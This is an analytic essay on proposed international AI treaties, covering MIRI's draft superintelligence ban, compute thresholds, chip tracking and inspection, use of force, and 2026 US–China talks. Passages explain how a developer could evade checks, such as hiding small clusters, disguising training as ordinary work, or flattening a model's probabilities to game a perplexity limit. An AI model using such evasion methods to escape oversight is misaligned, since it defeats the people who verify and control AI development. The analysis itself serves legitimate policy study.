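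The strategy takes the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, as a model for the organisation's early years. The community's High Authority could give orders to companies in six countries, yet governments still restrained it. When unsold coal piled up in 1959 and the Authority sought emergency powers to limit production, ministers refused. But the Authority relied on national courts and officials to enforce its decisions. An organisation that could enforce its own decisions with AI would be much harder to restrain.

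The plan's method of securing a treaty conflicts with the principle the treaty might serve. The plan advises European states to press reluctant countries to cooperate by warning of escalating action against dangerous AI projects, with missile strikes as the last step. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force is void. The plan's author calls these statements warnings, not threats, but admits being unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

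Separating the powers would be safer. An international body could inspect and report without running any frontier AI, while states kept the power to enforce the rules. This would be slower, and it would fail against a project that was already far ahead. Inspections and limits on compute would therefore have to catch such a project early.

### Protecting governments that repress their people

A treaty that protected the work of public authorities would also cover a police state's ministries, and could help them silence people. In 2009 China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed an agreement that treats the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems, or to their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment, as a security threat. Under similar wording, a government could describe an AI that translated banned news as an attack on its ability to govern. Such governments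 might well help to write the treaty. Koh, in remarks reported by Harvard Law School, describes authoritarian governments filling the gaps left by American nonparticipation.

A treaty principle that protects states' ability to govern could also strengthen despotic governments. This risk is smaller if the principle covers parliaments, courts and election offices, which are public authorities as well. A president who uses AI to bypass parliament or intimidate judges would then violate it, even if the president becomes better able to govern. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's AI convention takes this approach by including the separation of powers and judicial independence. A treaty could further reduce this risk by stating that nothing in it justifies violating human rights.

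But governments can sign such clauses and ignore them. Russia and Iran are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China would probably reject a treaty that required independent courts, and without China the treaty would not cover many of the leading AI companies. Weaker wording might persuade China to join, but it would make the treaty more useful to censors.

A treaty could ban the use of AI to disable a short list of services, such as hospitals, water supplies, power grids and pension offices. These services help people under any government, and a ban this narrow would give censors very little justification for restricting speech. The list could leave out police and intelligence services, which least deserve protection in a repressive state, although this would also leave democracies' police unprotected. Elections might also have to stay off the list if autocracies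 refused to include them, but democracies could protect one another's elections in a separate protocol.

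## Treaties that would limit and inspect AI development

Some researchers want a treaty that restricts AI development and has inspectors look for secret projects. A ban on using AI to disable hospitals or power grids would still let companies build ever more capable systems. Proposals range from a halt that could last decades to limits that companies would agree among themselves.

### MIRI's draft agreement

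The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that developers are not on track to make it safe. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers had worked out how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime.

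The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. They could later admit other members. A technical body would keep a register of chips, approve training methods and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

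The draft bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning to use more than 10²² FLOP would first have to let inspectors examine its code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A laboratory in Paris would therefore need both American and Chinese approval to train even a medium-sized model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, or further training of an existing model. This limit matters most for models that people downloaded before the treaty, because nobody could recall those.

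Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold is a judgement about what is safe and enforceable. *Article II*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it as twice the limit that the book called clearly safe.

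The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

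A state that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other parties could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those in countries that had never joined. A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to help the others make sure it could not build superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to help.

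### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for AI arithmetic. Training never reaches a chip's full speed, so this estimate assumes 40% of it. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, operations a second, and take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. The table compares these 16 chips with a data centre of 100,000 H100s.

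| Training compute | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | 5 years | 7 hours |

The owner of a small, undeclared cluster could easily pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP but would need years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years respectively, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Ten such clusters linked together, costing about $5 million in total, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months at the slower speed. This is why the draft forbids owners to split up their chips to avoid monitoring, and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

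A government with a large data centre could expel the inspectors and break the limit the same day. It would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest models had already passed by 2025. The other parties would have only weeks to respond.

By 2025, 10²⁴ FLOP was already a low limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times as much, and some 30 models had used more than 10²⁵. New models would have to be trained with less compute than many existing ones. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international thresholds that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This 10,000-fold range shows that experts do not know how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

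### How better algorithms erode the limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it legally with the inspectors' approval. After about another four years it would take 10²², and a developer could train it in 18 days on sixteen unmonitored chips.

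Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Research restrictions could slow progress without stopping it. If they reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold drop in the compute needed would take about 11 years instead of four.

The council could instead keep lowering the limits. To match a threefold yearly gain, it would have to cut them by about 9% a month. If disagreement between the United States and China stopped the cuts for two years, the limits would in effect become nine times looser. Lower limits would also eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

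The draft's focus on training is also dated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research much. They wrote that if models could do so, a treaty would also have to control how people used finished models, which would require more intrusive checks. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would probably need those checks.

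### Waiting for signs of danger

MIRI's treaty would stop large training runs even if tests had found nothing wrong. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let them continue unless tests revealed an unacceptable risk. It also has a compute threshold, but crossing it would only trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to make the developer pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the proposal, counts loss of control among these risks in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*.

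This conditional treaty would give up much less than a halt would if advanced AI turned out to be safe. But it depends on tests, and Britain's safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes to a question can alter the results, and testers cannot think of every way a model might do harm.

Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He suggests looking for evidence that would persuade politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make such a weapon. Such a trial might take months, and developers could train a better model before it ended.

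Rivals would also have to trust each other's institutes. Only American testers with security clearance might be allowed to examine an American company's most sensitive models, so China would have to accept their findings. An institute under pressure from its own government might overlook a small breach by an important company, and then a larger one.

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban on the grounds that tests are weak. As Scholefield and colleagues report, he and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their systems are safe, instead of leaving governments to prove that they are dangerous. Developers could not build a system without proof that it is safe. Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, to be reviewed at yearly meetings. Sixteen H100s would reach that cap in under two days. Elsewhere they proposed that only an international consortium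 should develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A consortium would preserve some of the benefits of frontier AI, but other countries would then depend on whoever controlled the consortium. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly of this kind with a non-proliferation regime and a regime based on verification, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

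In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the process by which companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify and audit compliance. Rules on this process could include steps that a compute cap does not cover, such as security checks before release. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a required test even if experts disagree about what the result means. But a company could complete every step and still release a dangerous model, so the rules would also need to include some power to stop a project.

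### Limits that companies would set themselves

OpenAI offered a less restrictive plan on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

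A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. At each point, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those were 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

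Unlike a limit on FLOP, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because a model that predicts text equally well with a third of the compute reaches the same limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Perplexity is easier to forecast. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues found that language models' text prediction improves in a regular way as developers add compute and data.

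But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and a limit on it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A model trained this way can become much better at writing software without becoming any better at predicting text.

A company might game the measure by flattening its model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. If the company lowers that probability to 40% and keeps every other word below 40%, perplexity doubles to 2.5 and the model looks weaker, but it still ranks the same word first. An auditor with full access could reverse this trick but might miss a subtler one. Perplexity would therefore be more useful as one warning sign among several than as the only limit.

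Companies could adopt limits faster than governments could ratify a treaty, but any company could refuse to join, or could leave when it fell behind. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* pointed out how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree. Competition law could also block an agreement, since it often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. In that case, governments would have to approve the arrangement, and they could ask for inspections in return.

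### Finding chips and checking what they do

A government can check some things by itself, such as by using satellites to look for large data centres, but other checks need the rival's cooperation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a LessWrong post, surveys both kinds of method.

AI chips are easier to track than software because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to find and register their existing clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and report large training runs.

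Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, costing about $30 million, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors could therefore miss a cluster of that size and still keep a secret project well behind the frontier, provided algorithms didn't improve much.

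Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Limiting the speed of connections between chips could therefore make a large training run impractical while still allowing a chatbot service. Reinforcement learning weakens this check because the model spends much of the training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

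Inspectors can also require the operator to log every job, then rerun a sample on chips they trust. If 5% of the jobs are forbidden training disguised as ordinary work and inspectors rerun 60 jobs at random, the chance of including at least one disguised job is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A modest sample can therefore be enough to deter cheating, but only on chips the inspectors know about.

Chips might one day report on their own use without revealing the owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues expect this to take two to five years to develop if the chips must resist tampering by capable states, so inspectors would need to be on site at first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, divides the available verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It stresses that the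 methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors a large civilian industry around the clock, covering more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved material. But before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. The agency later gained broader rights to visit undeclared places. An AI treaty would need such rights from the start, because the register of chips could be accurate and still leave out a secret data centre.

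Exact limits can cause disputes too. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to estimate an explosion's size from its tremors. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better checks. To avoid a similar argument, MIRI's draft specifies how to count operations at different levels of precision. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators could likewise begin with large data centres and leave small clusters for later.

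The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly for fear of retaliation or embarrassment. MIRI's draft copies the idea but requires the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre. Scher and colleagues count on each country's spies to supplement the inspections, but it would be better to deny the suspected country a vote.

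The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then built a vast secret programme to make them. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet programme shows the risk of treaties that rely on trust. Inspectors can count and destroy missiles years after a factory made them. A finished AI model is harder to control because it fits on a few disks and a spy can copy it, so inspectors have to catch a forbidden training run while it is happening.

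### Time for safety and less reason to race

The main argument for limits is that safety research needs more time than a race allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, similarly argues that racing ahead of China might provide only a couple of months for safety work. A joint halt could last as long as that work required. It would also give governments time to prepare for unemployment and to stop a few people from gaining too much power.

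A halt would also make some safety research harder. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest problems to appear only in very capable systems, which researchers could not build during a halt. These researchers could still study existing models, but they might not learn whether their methods worked on stronger ones.

Limits could also make it rational to stop racing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In a simple game with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2, because it risks losing control of its AI, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is rational for a country only if it thinks the other will probably hold back too.

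If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one half. But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the expected payoff from racing would be 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if leaders believe that winning the race would be worse than both countries holding back.

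Even leaders who believe this need confidence in their rival. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma, and quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that China might not pause if the United States did. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In the game, inspections would help by raising *p*, but they would not sway a leader who thought the payoff from racing alone was 4.

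### Lost benefits, secret projects and powerful enforcers

The harm from halting AI development would depend on what better AI could do and how long the halt lasted. If more capable AI could prevent 20 million deaths a year, which is a deliberately generous guess, a five-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is 1.25% of the world's 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. A 30-year delay would have to lower it by more than 7.5 points.

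Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, but nobody knows how much of that risk a halt would remove. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a halt. Exempting medical AI would reduce the benefits lost to a halt. The parties could agree to a shorter first period, after which a new body would decide what developers must show before they resume.

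Critics also fear that countries that comply would fall behind those that cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress AI's potential to amplify a state's power. The greater that potential, the more a country could gain from a secret project. Openness could put democracies at a disadvantage, because journalists and employees might expose an American violation more easily than a Chinese one. The draft offers informants asylum and protection from retaliation, but an engineer at a closed military site might have no safe way to make contact.

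The checks themselves could move a state towards the despotic Leviathan. Officials would record where AI researchers worked and could punish them for publishing or teaching banned ideas. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case. An AI ban would affect many more people than the nuclear law does, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

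Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race is more dangerous for freedom, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some surveillance, but not to give two governments a veto over everyone else's research. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and those that joined would have no vote on the council unless its existing members admitted them. A fairer council would include other countries and let researchers appeal to an independent court.

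### Force against a data centre outside the treaty

Governments that don't accept the danger may refuse to join. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* therefore calls for strict enforcement. Except in an emergency, MIRI's draft treaty would require trade sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council before anyone used force. An attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping superintelligence, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

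The draft bases this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might take months, by people who intend no attack, hardly meets this standard.

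Some lawyers take a broader view and would let a state act when it has its last chance to prevent a catastrophic attack. Supporters of the clause could say that this chance comes before superintelligence exists, because nobody could stop it afterwards. But this argument equates losing control of a machine with an attack by the state where the machine was built. It also requires a level of confidence about the danger that experts do not share.

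Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents. These show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they don't establish that doing so is legal. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, although few governments protested when Israel bombed a Syrian one in 2007.

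A treaty could not make it legal to attack a country that had never joined it. Members could promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but their promise would not bind that country, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise force if it found a threat to peace. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, whether or not the state had signed the relevant treaties. A resolution on AI would need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

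*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes its legal position harder to defend. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost less than $2 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A university outside the treaty could spend that on a translation model, and the draft would presume it was trying to build superintelligence. The requirement of proportionality ought to protect the university, but a hostile neighbouring state would have a ready excuse to act against it. The document acknowledges that its first version was written by people "not well-versed in international law".

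Similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues make it explicit because they think clear consequences deter better. The threat would be least convincing against a nuclear-armed country such as Russia or India, which could retaliate. Refusing to sell such a country AI chips would be much safer and generally legal, but it would work only until the country could make or smuggle in enough chips.

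## Whether the United States and China would accept binding rules

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading AI models, so a treaty without either country would do little to limit AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they announced no limit on what companies may build.

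### What the summits produced

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to start a governmental dialogue on AI, according to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). They also set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that this board will bargain over farm products, energy and consumer goods, but not over AI or advanced chips. The talks on AI could therefore be limited to exchanging views.

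When Xi visited Washington in September, both governments published almost the same two promises, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

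A near miss at sea may have prompted the incident channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship that spring, during the war with Iran. Its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and negotiators met for eight hours in New York two days later. Neither government has linked the two events, so the connection is inferred from their timing.

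On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

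The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent then described an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement but did not specify the guardrails. Accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November or counted the presidents' conversation as that exchange. There is no sign that either produced a testing method or a threshold for alerts.

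At the same meeting, Xi asked for cooperation on safety while Trump opposed global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### Promises that nobody can break

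The two governments have promised to talk and to create a communication channel, so neither would break a promise by training a larger model. It would also be hard to accuse either of failing to report an incident, because they have not published a definition of "incident". According to Huxiu, it is unresolved who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security.

States have agreed to a clearer reporting duty before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if radiation could reach another country and endanger people there. The report must include the time, exact location and likely cause of the accident. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents could be just as specific.

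A channel also depends on both sides being willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, favour regular contact before an emergency. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum could be the more useful of the two agreements if an AI error sends soldiers towards a ship.

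The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, but some proposed limits on AI would have to last for decades.

### When a state would keep a bargain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that secretly breaks an AI treaty gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, while complying gains it 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. Complying is therefore the better choice when the chance of detection exceeds one third. In general, the threshold is the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught.

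Fear of falling behind raises the expected gain from cheating. If leaders suspect that their rival is cheating too, a secret project might save them from defeat as well as give them an advantage. If the gain rises to 40 as a result, the chance of detection has to exceed two thirds to deter cheating.

Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, makes compliance more attractive. Suppose an undetected project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that the government counts as a loss of 100. The project's expected gain falls from 10 to 5, and complying becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. At a 10% chance of disaster, the expected gain falls to zero, and the government would comply even without inspectors. But if leaders valued the project at 40, the same 10% chance would reduce the expected gain only to 30, and inspectors would still need a 60% chance of catching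 them.

Faster AI progress can also make cheating harder to detect. If inspectors have a 15% chance each year of finding a secret project, they have a 39% chance of finding one that takes three years, which is enough to deter cheating in the original example. If better methods shorten the project to one year, the chance falls to 15%, even though the inspectors are just as effective.

The loss of 20 assumes that somebody would punish the cheat. Other countries might hesitate to impose sanctions on a major trading partner, and if they discovered the project only after it had succeeded, the cheat might be too strong to punish. If weaker punishment reduced the loss to 5, the chance of catching a cheat would again have to exceed two thirds to deter cheating. Inspectors could also wrongly accuse a government that had complied. If that happened 10% of the time and led to the full loss of 20, complying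 would be worth −2, and the chance of catching a real cheat would have to exceed 40%.

Neither Trump nor Xi has revealed how he would fill in these numbers. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which suggests he puts a high value on winning. Xi's calls for cooperation may reflect fear of losing control, but China, being behind, also has an interest in slowing the United States.

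The race is close enough to worry both sides. According to figures Huxiu cites from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464 in a ranking based on users' preferences. With that gap, users would prefer the American model in about 55% of direct comparisons. These figures are from earlier in the year and are weak evidence about military uses or AI research, where a small lead might matter more.

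### Whether to start with talks

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of AI in its own interest, whatever the other does. Officials would share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, and warn each other about new threats. He suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

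The talks would also let each side judge how well the other understands a risk. American officials could ask how Chinese laboratories test for it rather than rely on a Chinese colleague's assurance that China takes it very seriously. Vague answers would suggest a poor understanding. Sheehan admits that good answers wouldn't guarantee action. A well-prepared delegation might also know nothing about a secret military project.

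In the invented example, sharing safety methods would make a secret project more tempting. If sharing cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, the gain from a secret project would rise from 5 to 9, and inspectors would need a 31% chance of finding it, instead of 20%, to deter it. I would still share the methods, because no treaty limits the race today and they could make projects less likely to end in disaster.

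Sheehan also opposes offering China access to American chips in exchange for promises on safety. He thinks a government that treats safety work as a concession would do it badly. This is persuasive for research, which depends on people's effort, but less so for inspections. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre even if the government let them in for purely selfish reasons. Chips may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told an interviewer in November that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips and so had ordered few of the H200s that the United States allows them to buy.

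The policy writers MacCarthy and Schonander also favour a modest technical exchange. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, which helped to settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But those scientists already had a signed treaty and a precise question to answer. An exchange on AI would be more useful if it also had a precise question, such as whether an inspector can distinguish a training run from customers' ordinary use of a model.

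Another view is that each country should regulate its own companies first. China already does this to some extent, and Sheehan describes its rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register and test models, and he thinks this has not dramatically slowed innovation. The United States would need comparable powers before it could comply with a treaty, because a government can't report on training runs it has no right to examine.

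Each country can adopt domestic rules without its rival's consent, which is a strong reason to begin with them. But China built its regulatory system largely to control information, and a model can pass a test for forbidden political content and still be able to help with a cyberattack. Domestic rules also do not remove the fear of falling behind. Opponents of each new restriction can argue that the other country will take advantage of it, and an international agreement could weaken that argument.

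### Rules after a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has suggested that durable rules may come only after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The near miss with the cargo ship would be a similar case on a smaller scale, if it did lead to the incident channel.

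Other crises have produced less. COVID-19 emerged in late 2019, but members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Even then, they left the details of sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them to further talks. The pandemic affected almost everyone, but governments disagreed about who should pay and share.

Governments agreed on the Chernobyl convention quickly, partly because negotiators could build on guidelines for reporting accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. Governments could similarly prepare for an AI crisis by writing the rules now, even if nobody will sign them yet.

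Waiting for a crisis is still a bad plan. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, but an AI disaster might be too large to recover from. A smaller disaster could make cooperation harder, for example if hackers used a Chinese model to cut off power in Texas and American politicians blamed the Chinese government. A crisis is most likely to help if both countries see it as a shared accident and have a specific remedy available.

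### How a treaty could fail inside China

Ratification would probably be easy in China once the Communist Party's leaders had decided on it. Compliance would be harder to ensure, because companies and local officials might break the treaty without the leaders' knowledge, or the leaders might break it in secret.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021 but could not keep the industry closed, though few other governments could have closed so much of it so quickly. Like AI training, mining fills buildings with chips that use a lot of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about 75% in September 2019 to zero in July 2021, soon after the crackdown. By September it was back above 20%, as miners resumed work in secret. The estimates relied on where miners' internet connections appeared to be, so some miners may have hidden their locations and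 never stopped.

The Montreal Protocol had banned production of CFC-11 by 2010, but Rigby and colleagues found in 2019 that emissions of the gas from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, mainly because of two provinces. Foreign scientists had detected the gas before the Chinese government acknowledged a problem. Emissions fell again after a crackdown. Inspectors checking AI development would have no such trace in the air to measure. Local governments might also protect a data centre they had subsidised, particularly if their officials' careers depended on economic growth.

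Secrecy within a government is another obstacle. During arms talks with the United States around 1970, a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. Chinese diplomats might likewise promise access to facilities that they know little about and cannot order the army to open. In September, according to Huxiu, China had not said clearly who would handle the incident channel, while Bessent was leading for the United States.

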